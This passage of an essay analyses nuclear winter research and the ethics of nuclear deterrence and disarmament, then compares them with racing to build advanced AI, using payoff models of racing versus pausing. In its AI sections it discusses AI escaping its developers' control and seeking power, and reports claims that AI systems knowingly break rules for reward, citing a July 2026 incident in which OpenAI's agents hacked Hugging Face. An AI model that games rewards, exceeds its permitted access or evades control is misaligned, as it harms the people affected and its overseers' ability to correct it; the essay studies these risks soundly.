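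The effect on the climate depends largely on how high the soot goes. Rain soon washes it out of the lower atmosphere, but in the stratosphere, the stable layer above the weather, it can stay for years. Soot is dark, so sunlight heats it and the air around it, and the warm air carries it higher. Smoke from Canadian wildfires rose into the stratosphere this way in 2017.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, describes how the soot would spread around the world and block sunlight. Land would cool quickly and the oceans more slowly, though cold oceans could then keep temperatures down for decades. Rainfall would change within two weeks, and damage to the ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light. Crops would fail because of cold, darkness and drought. In one simulation of a large war, which Eos describes,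 sunlight at the surface falls by about 75 per cent and rainfall by 58 per cent, and after two or three years the temperature is nearly 10°C below normal.

### Carl Sagan's threshold

Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the first nuclear winter study in December 1983. They simulated wars in which several thousand megatons exploded (a megaton is equivalent to a million tonnes of TNT). In these simulations, average light levels fell to a few per cent of normal, and land temperatures dropped to between −15 and −25°C. They also found that about 100 megatons, a small fraction of the superpowers' arsenals, could bring freezing temperatures in summer if the bombs fell on major cities.

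The astronomer Carl Sagan (not Scott Sagan, who defends threats against military targets) drew a policy argument from the study. If burning enough cities would cause a climatic catastrophe, there should be some number of warheads above which a war becomes a disaster for everyone. He put that number very roughly at 500 to 2,000. A state with a larger arsenal could destroy itself with a successful first strike. He wanted the superpowers to cut their forces below the threshold so that no miscalculation or mad leader could cause the catastrophe.

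Edward Teller, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, called him a "propagandizer". According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), Teller did not directly deny that the climate might cool, but argued there were too many uncertainties to know. One difficulty with the threshold is that it depends on the targets as well as the number of warheads. Attacks on missile silos in open country would burn far less than the same number of attacks on cities.

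In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published a milder estimate. Turco's team had modelled a single column of air over land. Thompson and Schneider used a three-dimensional model in which winds carried heat from the oceans to the continents, and the cooling was smaller and shorter, more like autumn than winter. They thought the most apocalyptic conclusions were now very unlikely, and they saw no plausible threshold for severe effects. They still expected a large war to seriously harm agriculture, including in countries that took no part in it.

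### The famine estimates

Scientists returned to the subject in 2007 with better climate models. Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes the most comprehensive attempt to estimate the famine that nuclear winter would cause, which Lili Xia and colleagues published in 2022. They ran linked models of climate, crops and fisheries with six amounts of soot. The five smaller amounts represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest a war between Russia and the United States and its allies.

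| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Killed by the bombs | Without food after two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

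The last column is out of 6.7 billion people, the 2010 population of the countries in the study. The figures assume that international food trade stops, that people eat half of the grain normally fed to livestock, and that each country keeps as many people alive as it can and gives the rest no food.

The estimates depend heavily on these assumptions. Xia's team calculated that if countries shared food equally, wasted none and gave people all the crops normally fed to animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Existential Crunch cites later work suggesting that continued trade and rapid adaptation could prevent many of the famine deaths, perhaps all of them, but also research predicting severe disruption to trade after even a small nuclear war. Exporting countries restricted rice sales during the much milder crisis of 2007–2008, so it would be optimistic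 to expect generous sharing after a nuclear war. The table is best read as an estimate of what would happen if governments mostly failed to cooperate.

### How much soot would rise

The estimates also assume that the soot rises high enough, which scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory dispute. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess 2020) compares their work with a 2014 study by Michael Mills and colleagues. Both teams used the same climate model and assumed that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs exploded over South Asian cities.

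Mills's team assumed that 5 million tonnes of soot would reach a height of 9 to 13.5 kilometres. In their model, sunlight then lifted most of it into the stratosphere within weeks. The average surface temperature fell to its lowest in 1,000 years, ozone over populated areas dropped by 20 to 50 per cent, and growing seasons shortened by up to 40 days.

Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated the fires themselves. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority stayed low enough for rain to reach it, and much of it was gone within two months. Significant effects on global temperature lasted no more than five years, and there was no nuclear winter. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, their results resembled the earlier group's. The two groups therefore agree fairly well about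 how soot at that height would affect the climate, but disagree about whether fires would lift it there.

Alan Robock, a co-author of the 2014 study, and two colleagues objected that the simulated Los Alamos fire was too weak. The simulation burned a generic suburb of Atlanta, partly because staff at a weapons laboratory were reluctant to choose a foreign city as a target. Robock's group calculated that the suburb had 0.14 grams of fuel per square centimetre near the explosion, but a firestorm needs about 4. The simulation also covered only 40 minutes, while the wartime firestorms burned for hours. It left out the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, which helps smoke rise.

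Reisner's team ran the simulation again with more fuel. With 4 grams per square centimetre, the fire made about twice as much soot as before. With 72 grams, it made only about six times as much because it ran short of oxygen, but that would still be about 22 million tonnes, more than Mills assumed. The team said they had overstated the amount by a factor of 10 to 100 by treating all the burned fuel as soot, and correcting for this would reduce it to between 0.2 and 2 million tonnes. They also argued that South Asian cities are mostly concrete, which burns poorly and collapses into rubble that smothers fires, and that condensing water might wash out more soot than it lifted.

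The Los Alamos team deserves credit for simulating a step that others had assumed, but it did not simulate the fire in dispute. Existential Crunch adds that outsiders cannot easily get the team's data and code to check the result. It also says that a small number of researchers have produced most of the evidence for nuclear winter, often from the same model runs. Ross notes that the weapons laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear posture, and that the scientists who first raised the alarm wanted to warn people about nuclear war. These motives are a reason to want independent checks, but they are not evidence about how much soot would rise.

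Reisner estimated in 2019 that a significant climate effect would require attacks on at least 50 to 100 cities in a region. If he is right, a limited war might not have such an effect, but a war between the largest nuclear powers still could.

The National Academies committee took no side in the dispute, ran no models of its own and attached no death toll to any war. It called the ability to simulate the climate "relatively robust" but found much less understanding of fires and of how people would respond. It proposed that researchers model exchanges of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads and a single explosion, all far smaller than the wars in the 1980s studies, and recommended that several teams run the same cases on different models.

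The United Nations is preparing its first study of the subject since 1988. A panel of 21 scientists will report in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) records that governments and scientists discussed the panel's work in New York in April 2026. In a submission to the panel in February, Existential Crunch said that existing estimates of the likelihood of nuclear winter ranged from impossible to guaranteed.

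### The attacker, the survivors and the bystanders

Some scientists call the attacker's predicament "self-assured destruction". In Xia's model, 47 million tonnes of soot cuts the food available in the United States by 79 to 86 per cent, depending on what happens to livestock. An American government that put that much soot into the air by burning a rival's cities could lose most of its own harvests even if no weapon exploded on its territory. Burning the cities would be wrong anyway, but this gives even a selfish government a reason not to.

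Nuclear winter weakens Kavka's defence of deterrence. He held that threatening retaliation was permissible because nothing else would reliably prevent an attack. If a large attack would ruin the attacker even without retaliation, fear of that outcome may prevent it, provided the attacker believes the science.

Nuclear winter also makes retaliation look worse. A government that has lost its cities and burns the enemy's in return may put more soot over the fields its own survivors depend on. Kavka and Kenny already thought revenge pointless, but here it would also harm the people for whom the government was taking revenge. The amount of added harm is uncertain because, as the National Academies note, the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough. Under Lewis's limited policy, an officer who retaliates only as far as it would be right would have to consider the harm from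 the soot, which is another reason to avoid striking cities.

The extra harm also affects Kavka's calculation. If the threat cuts the chance of attack from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, as in the earlier figures, it is worth making only if retaliation would do less than nine times as much harm as the attack. Retaliation could exceed that limit once starvation in neutral countries is counted, unless the first attack had already caused most of the famine.

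Bystanders may suffer more from the cold than the countries at war. In Xia's scenario with 27 million tonnes of soot, a war between India and Pakistan cuts the food available in India by 2 per cent, in the United States by 62 per cent, in China by 64 per cent and in Russia by 83 per cent. These figures assume that trade stops and farmers keep their livestock, and they exclude bomb damage. Colder countries lose more food because their crops have less warmth to spare. The nuclear winter that India's and Pakistan's weapons could cause is therefore mainly a danger to people in other countries.

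This strengthens Lackey's complaint about unfair risks. He supposed 200 million foreign deaths, but more people than that go without food in even the smallest of Xia's wars. The threat would work even if these people were not in danger, so by Dworkin's test their deaths would be a side effect. They therefore fall under Kenny's objection to disproportionate harm rather than the strict prohibition on intentional killing. Ross reports that fear of severe climatic disruption was an important reason states supported the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

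### Large attacks and small ones

Nuclear winter strengthens the case for disarming in two ways. It makes nuclear war worse, which increases W in the condition for disarming, and a country that gives up a large arsenal can no longer cause the catastrophe itself. But leaders who believe in nuclear winter should also be more afraid of starting a war. If their fear lowers the chance of war under deterrence, it offsets some of the increase in W.

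The prospect of nuclear winter may also protect a country that has disarmed, because an enemy with no retaliation to fear could still fear the smoke from its own attack. This protection depends on what the enemy believes. Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at Los Alamos, suggested to the National Academies committee in 2023 that America's rivals were less guided by science and so would not be held back. Ross replies that Mikhail Gorbachev took nuclear winter far more seriously than the Reagan administration did, and that China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the new UN study. These are signs of concern, but a government can vote for a study without changing its war plans. An enemy that accepted the Los Alamos results might also not worry about the smoke from a limited attack.

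Small attacks are a bigger problem for the argument. Destroying one or two cities to force a surrender, the attack McMahan found most plausible, would put too little soot into the air to threaten the attacker's harvests. So nuclear winter discourages the massive attack he already considered unlikely, but not nuclear blackmail. Nuclear winter also complicates Lackey's fifteen-to-one ratio of casualties in a two-sided war to those in a one-sided attack. The ratio could be much lower if the one-sided attack were large enough to cause a global famine, and much higher if it were a small coercive strike.

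### Why the finding favours small arsenals over none

Cooling depends on how many cities burn, so a state can remove most of its contribution to the danger without giving up its last weapons. Carl Sagan used his threshold to argue for such cuts. Once all arsenals are too small to cause a nuclear winter, eliminating the remaining weapons has no further climate benefit. It would still prevent the direct deaths from a small nuclear war, but that is the older argument for disarmament, which still has to be weighed against the risk of blackmail.

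How small an arsenal must be to be safe for the climate depends on which study is right. If Reisner is right, forces of a few dozen warheads would be safe. But in Xia's results, 250 warheads of 100 kilotons, roughly the size of the British or French stockpile, leave 2.1 billion people without food. Those results also suggest that moderate cuts to the largest arsenals achieve little, since even a cut of nearly 90 per cent, from 4,400 warheads to 500, only halves the number of people without food. This comparison is rough because the two simulated wars have different targets.

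If Thompson and Schneider were right that nuclear winter has no threshold, every cut helps somewhat and there is no obvious place to stop. Supporters of complete disarmament can then argue that even the last hundred warheads are worth removing. But further cuts help the climate less as the arsenal shrinks, while the risk of leaving a rival with a nuclear monopoly comes mainly from the last cuts.

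A small arsenal usually has to threaten cities to work as a deterrent, and cities produce the most soot when they burn. So the number of weapons and the choice of targets have to be considered together.

### A danger that begins before use

Advanced AI may also threaten its owner if its makers lose control of it. Like nuclear winter, this risk undermines the assumption that having more of a powerful technology than one's rival always makes one safer. But a state that fears nuclear winter can keep its warheads and resolve not to burn cities with them, because warheads do not cool the climate while they sit in silos. An AI system may become dangerous while its developer is training or testing it, before anyone has decided to use it against a rival. A developer that fears losing control therefore can't protect itself just by promising not to attack anyone, and may have to hold back from building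 the system.

The evidence also differs in kind. Scientists who disagree about nuclear winter share a climate model, can draw on evidence from wildfires and volcanic eruptions, and know that they disagree mainly about how cities burn. Experiments on building materials could narrow that disagreement. Researchers can test AI systems and study their failures, but they have no agreed model for estimating the probability of a catastrophe from what they observe. Hubinger's estimate, for instance, concerns systems that mostly do not exist yet. The danger from AI could still be greater than that of nuclear winter, but a developer asked to give up its lead because of that danger has less evidence to check the claim against.

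## A weapon aimed at a rival and a hazard shared by everyone

A nuclear arsenal endangers its owner mainly through war. If every enemy disappeared, a warhead could still go off by accident or be stolen and detonated, but it would destroy a city rather than the whole country. Advanced AI might escape its builder's control even in a world with only one government and one AI laboratory.

Unilaterally scrapping missiles gives a rival less to fear and fewer targets, so most of the safety it brings depends on how the rival responds. Stopping work on AI directly removes one possible accident, but if a rival carries on, the same accident can happen in the rival's laboratory. Loss of control is a hazard shared by everyone, so it would harm the people who stopped as much as the people who didn't.

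In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say that a country racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of what it builds. The first two dangers are familiar from past arms races. The third arises because developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour they like, without knowing why a system produces it. A system that behaves well in training may behave differently elsewhere, and gaining power and surviving would help it achieve almost any goal.

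The paper claims that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward, and it cites reports on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. An AI that can do this is still far from one that nobody can stop. The paper also quotes a 2023 review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI threatens human survival or that it doesn't.

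AI would also bring back the older dangers of nuclear rivalry. It could shorten the time leaders have to decide in a crisis. Both sides might also think they would win a war, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles.

### Why domination stays on the scale

Someone can accept all of this and still want to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for racing before they attack it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. The argument has four premises:

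- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- A country that controlled AGI while its competitors did not could dominate them, because automated labour would speed up its economy and its science, and so strengthen its armed forces.
- Each country's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gains that power.
- Some other country is racing already or is likely to start.

If the premises are true, a state that holds back alone may avoid causing a catastrophe but end up under a rival's rule. Opponents of unilateral nuclear disarmament had the same fear. Some analysts worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines or run a leak-proof missile defence, which would leave a nuclear state without its deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them.

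Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the second premise because a small lead may not be enough to dominate a rival. If capabilities rise in steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. Large leads are hard to build because each advance at the frontier may cost more than the last, and hard to keep because well-resourced spies can steal a model. A frightened rival could also sabotage the leading project.

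These doubts support a short pause better than a long one. If domination requires a lead of fifteen steps, a developer that stops for six months runs little risk of being dominated, but one that stops for good will eventually fall that far behind.

A large lead could also open quickly through an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that progress that fast would make loss of control more likely, and a government without control of its AI could not use it to dominate others. That risk lowers the value of winning, but a rival might still win and keep control.

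### Aschenbrenner's case for a lead

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the danger of losing control of AI was a reason to race. He thought the United States should build a large lead over China and then "cash in" part of it by slowing down at the critical moment to make its systems safe. He thought it could also use its strong position to negotiate an international safety regime.

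His plan amounts to postponed unilateral restraint, which can last only as long as the leader's advantage. If China is about seven months behind, as the estimate quoted earlier suggests, the United States could devote seven months to extra safety work before China caught up. That would be enough if the remaining problems took six months to solve, but far too little if they took five years.

The lead may also be smaller than it looks. Pointing to the Soviet spies inside the wartime American atomic bomb project, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that AI laboratories would leak key ideas even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, so rivals would stay close behind, leaving the leader little time for safety work at the end (described in Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*).

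Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes China would not start a preventive war, and that it would either accept American terms or be defeated with tolerable losses. The plan also assumes that the US government would want to use its lead to improve safety, although the Trump administration has shown little concern for it. An American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home.

The most serious objection seems to be that a government that raced to gain a lead might not use it to slow down for safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much safety research consists of testing whether a system is dangerous, which achieves little unless someone can then stop its development or release. A government that had spent years treating every delay as helping China would have to accept one just when it seemed closest to winning. It might do so if the test results were frightening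 enough, but racing would have given it little practice at accepting delays.

### "Better dead than Red" with AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare the AI race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warn, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. If several powers took that gamble, they write, it would amount to "global Russian roulette".

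The arithmetic supports the warning. If each of several powers builds a system with an independent 10 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 19 per cent with two powers, 27 per cent with three and 41 per cent with five.

The slogan also fits AI less well than it fitted nuclear weapons. McMahan thought Americans would be much less likely to die in a nuclear war if their country disarmed, so someone who preferred "Red" to "dead" had a policy to support. The people of a country that gives up the AI race may be dominated and then die anyway if the winner loses control of its system, which makes giving up look worse. But they may also die if their own country keeps racing and loses control of its system, so a government can't assume that taking the extra risk will keep its people free.

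### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

People who think a race is inevitable usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In this game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, sums up the popular version of this argument as "if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse".

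The alternative is a game in which each side prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone, and races only because it fears holding back alone. Economists call this a coordination game. In *The Manhattan Trap*, written in December 2024, Katzke and Futerman (2025) called it a "trust dilemma" and argued that it described superintelligence better. They started from two assumptions that racers themselves make: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states put survival first. If both are true, they argued, a race could end in a great-power war, loss of control or the undermining of liberal democracy, so states should prefer to cooperate.

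*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the RAND research institute, gives the exact point at which one game turns into the other. In its model, two countries each choose normal development or accelerated development, which is faster and gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gains A and the second gains B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

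Accelerating therefore raises a country's expected gain by (0.5 − x)(A − B), the improvement in its chance of coming first multiplied by what coming first is worth. With invented values of 10 for A, 2 for B and 0.2 for x, the gain is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. One country's payoffs are then:

| Who accelerates | Small hazard (c = 1) | Large hazard (c = 4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither country | 6 | 6 |
| Only this country | 7.4 | 4.4 |
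| Both countries | 5 | 2 |
| Only the rival | 2.6 | −0.4 |

When the hazard is 1, less than the gain of 2.4, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. When the hazard is 4, a country whose rival holds back gets 6 by holding back too and only 4.4 by accelerating, so mutual restraint is stable if both countries expect it.

In the model, the more dangerous both sides believe the race to be, the less a country needs to trust its rival for restraint to be the better choice. Suppose a country thinks there is a probability t that its rival will hold back. Holding back is better by c − 2.4 if the rival does the same and worse by 2.4 if the rival accelerates, so it is the better choice when t is greater than 2.4/c. If the hazard, c, is 4, the country needs to be more than 60 per cent confident that its rival will hold back. If the hazard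 is 24, it needs to be more than 10 per cent confident.

But in this model, a country that is certain its rival will accelerate should accelerate too, however large the hazard is. The rival's acceleration already exposes both countries to the hazard, so c appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The shared hazard therefore removes the temptation to race only when the rival is holding back.

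The RAND paper acknowledges that this result assumes a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer adds more than 2.4 to the cost, the country should hold back even when its rival races. The assumption looks doubtful for loss of control, because something could go wrong in either of two hurried projects, and each may make the other hurry more.

Mutual restraint also requires both countries to see the same hazard. Suppose one puts the harm at 4 and the other at 1. In RAND's model, the second will accelerate, and the first, expecting this, should accelerate too. A government that wants mutual restraint therefore has to convince its rival of the danger as well as show that it can be trusted.

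RAND also considers a game with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round. Cooperation is easier when AGI probably won't arrive soon, because the countries have longer to benefit from careful progress and to punish cheating. By this logic, an agreement becomes harder to keep as AGI gets closer. Other recent models leave room for restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

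### A table that still slightly favours racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar argument with simpler numbers, of which they say only the order matters. They describe the game as supporters of racing see it, which is a standard prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because of the danger of catastrophe. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring domination.

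They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, and it is true that racing is no longer strictly dominant. But it is still never worse than holding back, and sometimes better. If the rival holds back, a country gets 3 either way. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A cautious government reading the table would probably still race.

The table understates their case because it subtracts the danger of catastrophe only when both countries race. A country racing alone could also lose control of its AI, though perhaps less often because it is under less pressure. Any deduction for this risk would make racing alone worth less than 3 and turn the game into the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described. The authors also note that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, a country could fare worse by racing against its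 rival than by holding back alone, and in that case it should hold back even if the rival races.

They mainly argue that a rival's choice to race depends partly on one's own. A country that races gives its rivals a reason to think they must race too, so believing that a race is inevitable can help cause one. They take no position on what to do about a rival that would race whatever happens, because they don't think any real rival fits that description.

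### When pausing lowers the risk of catastrophe

The games leave out how careful each side is. In RAND's model, for instance, both countries suffer the full harm whenever either accelerates, even if the careful one finishes first. Comparing the chances of catastrophe directly can take this into account.

Let s be the chance that a developer reaches advanced AI before its rival. Let m be the chance that its own system escapes control if it arrives first, and r the same chance for the rival's system. If the developer races, the total chance of catastrophe is:

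s·m + (1 − s)·r

In an invented example, one side in an AI race has a 60% chance of finishing first. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if it does and 30% if its rival does, so racing carries an overall risk of 24%. If that side pauses and the rival finishes first, the risk depends on how the rival behaves once it is no longer under pressure. Pausing reduces the risk if the rival becomes more careful and its risk falls to 20%, but increases it if the rival's risk stays at 30%.

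In general, pausing lowers the risk when r − r′, the drop in the rival's risk, is greater than s(r − m), the developer's chance of arriving first multiplied by how much safer it is than the rival. In the example, the rival's risk has to fall by more than 0.06.

The careful firm's defence, that its presence lowers a risk its rivals created, therefore depends on the gap between r and m. If the firm is no safer than its rival, any improvement in the rival justifies a pause. If it is less safe, it should pause even if the rival doesn't change. Most developers probably believe they are the careful ones. Two firms that each put their own risk at 0.2 and the other's at 0.3 may both conclude that they should race, though at least one of them is wrong.

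If keeping up forces the careful firm to cut its testing, and m rises from 0.2 to 0.3, racing is as risky as leaving the field to an unchanged rival.

How far r′ would fall depends on why the rival is careless. If it is rushing because it fears defeat, a pause might allow it to slow down. If it is rushing to make money, or doesn't believe in the danger, it may carry on. A paused developer could still try to lower r′ by publishing its safety research. Rendall and colleagues note that no state gains when a rival loses control of superintelligence. They also note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

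The formula also assumes that the race ends once one side has built its system. If the loser goes on to build its own, and the two accidents are independent, the chance that at least one system escapes is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 0.44. Letting the rival build alone is then safer, even if the risk from its system stays at 0.3.

If a careful developer wins, it protects the world from a careless rival only if it then stops the rival or persuades it to adopt safer methods. Stopping every other developer would take power close to domination. Without that power, careful laboratories don't make up for a careless one, because one escape is enough to endanger everyone. Rendall and colleagues call this a case of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious party decides the outcome for everyone.

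### Adding domination to the comparison

A rival can dominate only if it arrives first and keeps control of its system. Let k be the chance that a rival in that position would go on to dominate. The probability of domination is then (1 − s)(1 − r)k if the developer races and (1 − r′)k if it pauses. With the same invented values:

| | Racing | Pausing, r′ = 0.3 | Pausing, r′ = 0.2 | Pausing, r′ = 0.1 |
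| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Domination if k = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Domination if k = 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Suppose the rival's risk falls to 0.2 and k is 0.5. Pausing then lowers the chance of losing control by 4 percentage points and raises the chance of domination by 26 points. As in the nuclear comparison, pausing is worthwhile only if the disaster it makes less likely is bad enough. Here, losing control would have to be more than 6.5 times as bad as domination. If k is 0.1, that threshold falls to 1.3 times. The dispute about whether AGI would bring domination therefore matters as much as the dispute about how dangerous AGI is.

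A more careful rival is more likely to achieve domination, because it is more likely to keep control of the system it would use. A pause that relieves pressure on the rival therefore lowers the risk that it loses control but raises the risk that it dominates, although in this example the benefit is larger. If r′ falls to 0.1 and k is 0.5, the required ratio is about 2.2.

The table counts only domination by the rival, as a government looking after its own country would. People in a neutral country such as Kenya might fear domination by either side, so the fear that a rival will win is a much weaker argument against pausing there than in the US or China. If the developer would be as likely to dominate as its rival, the total chance that one of them does is 0.38 when both race, and 0.40 when the developer pauses and the rival's risk of losing control falls to 0.2. Pausing then raises the chance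 of domination by only 2 percentage points and lowers the chance of loss of control by 4, so neutral countries should want it as long as they think loss of control is more than half as bad as domination.

### What reviews of the nuclear analogy find

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history or theory to draw lessons for governing AI. They fall under the headings of early development of powerful technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules, none of which is specifically about unilateral disarmament. The writers usually justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies have civilian and military uses and could do harm on a global scale. They also note that AI is mostly software, changes faster than nuclear technology, comes mainly from private firms and is harder to monitor, and that there is no consensus about its dangers like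 the one about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It provides concepts such as deterrence and stability, warnings from policies that failed, and a reminder that governments once seriously discussed radical proposals. One was the 1946 Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one study in the review concludes that Moscow saw it as an attempt to secure American dominance. A leader that builds its lead first and offers a safety regime afterwards, as Aschenbrenner proposed, should expect similar suspicion.

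Hatz also finds that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, though they do see a possible arms race in its military uses. She describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines an arms race with a race for patents. In the model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and investing in safety can increase the risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

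The danger that an AI system escapes human control, with no enemy involved, gets little attention in comparisons with nuclear weapons. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) lists ten ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons, including that its advantages don't level off and that it had not yet caused mass deaths, but it doesn't list loss of control. That risk may matter little to someone designing an inspection agency, but it matters a great deal to a country deciding whether to stop alone, because it determines whether stopping removes the danger or leaves it in someone else's hands.

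### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

The case for racing assumes that a rival is racing or soon will be, and in American debates that rival is usually China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, found that neither Chinese public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supports the view that China is in a race to AGI. He concludes that American-associated actors have constructed and promoted this story almost entirely by themselves. Rendall and colleagues broadly agree, and add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit when governments fear foreign competition.

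Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that nobody was yet in a full race, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers moved freely between countries and many leading models were open to download. American policy has also been inconsistent. The US government has repeatedly loosened its export controls and has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government determined to win a race would be unlikely to do.

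This evidence is mostly about what China says and does in public, so it could miss a secret programme. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are also Rendall's two co-authors, and both papers rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh, so their agreement counts for less than it seems to. China's position may also be changing. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

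Even if China has no plan to reach superintelligence first, its laboratories could still get there by following the American ones or by steady work of their own. Its lack of hurry is a reason to put t, the chance that it would answer restraint with restraint, well above zero, which undermines the claim that the United States must race because China certainly will. It is much weaker evidence about r′, because an unhurried laboratory can still be careless.

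## Whether one small arsenal or one developer makes a difference

The comparison so far has involved two fairly evenly matched sides. But many of those considering restraint are among several parties doing much the same thing, and can reasonably ask whether stopping would change anything. British politicians and strategists have argued about this since the 1950s, because Britain's nuclear force has always been much smaller than America's.

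### The case for a British bomb

In July 1980 the British government announced that it would buy American Trident missiles to replace its ageing Polaris force. A single Polaris submarine carried more explosive power than all the munitions used in the Second World War. The defence secretary, Francis Pym, explained the decision in a memorandum, *Britain's Strategic Nuclear Force* (1980). Pym had great confidence in America's promise to defend Europe, but he thought deterrence depended on what Soviet leaders believed, and they might think they could overrun Europe without a nuclear war with the United States. If Britain could also retaliate, they would have to reckon with a second government, and an invasion would directly threaten that government's own survival.

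Strategists call this the "second centre of decision". *The Deterrence Theory of Sir Michael Quinlan* (Skeffington and Stirrup, 2026) traces the idea through the work of Quinlan, the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Defence from 1988 to 1992. A second centre adds more deterrence when an enemy has more doubt about the first. Suppose a Soviet planner puts the chance of American retaliation at u, and the chance that Britain would retaliate if America did not at b. The British force then raises the total chance of retaliation by (1 − u)b. If b is 0.5, the increase is 5 percentage points when u is 0.9, but 25 points when u is 0.5.

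Even British ministers would have struggled to estimate b. Solly Zuckerman, then chief scientific adviser, recalled the end of the Cuban missile crisis in a letter printed with *Nuclear Illusion and Reality*, McMahan's 1982 review of Zuckerman's book in the London Review of Books. He was sitting with the defence minister and the chiefs of staff when they learned that the Soviets had backed down. Lord Mountbatten asked what Britain would have done otherwise, and nobody knew. An enemy could not have known either, and a second centre is meant to create that uncertainty.

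In January 2000, Quinlan wrote in *Memorandum submitted by Sir Michael Quinlan* that the case for the British force was "markedly less cogent" than during the Cold War and now rested on a very general insurance against an uncertain future. He doubted that this would justify the cost of Trident if Britain were starting afresh, but Britain had already paid for the system. A speaker quoted in RUSI's *Renewing Britain's Independent Strategic Nuclear Deterrent* was more confident, arguing that a nuclear threat could return faster than Britain could rebuild its weapons. Governments have also said that a disarmed Britain would have to submit to a hostile nuclear state (recounted in Beach 2013, *How would Britain fare as a non-nuclear weapon state?*), which assumes that no ally would help.

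Britain's arsenal is weaker insurance against American withdrawal, because it depends heavily on the United States. *British nuclear weapons*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the force relies on American technology, materials and expertise, from targeting software to tritium supply. Pym said the final decision to fire belonged to the British government alone. If so, the weapons could help in a sudden crisis in which Washington stood aside, but they would be much less useful after a lasting break, when Britain would have to maintain them without American help.

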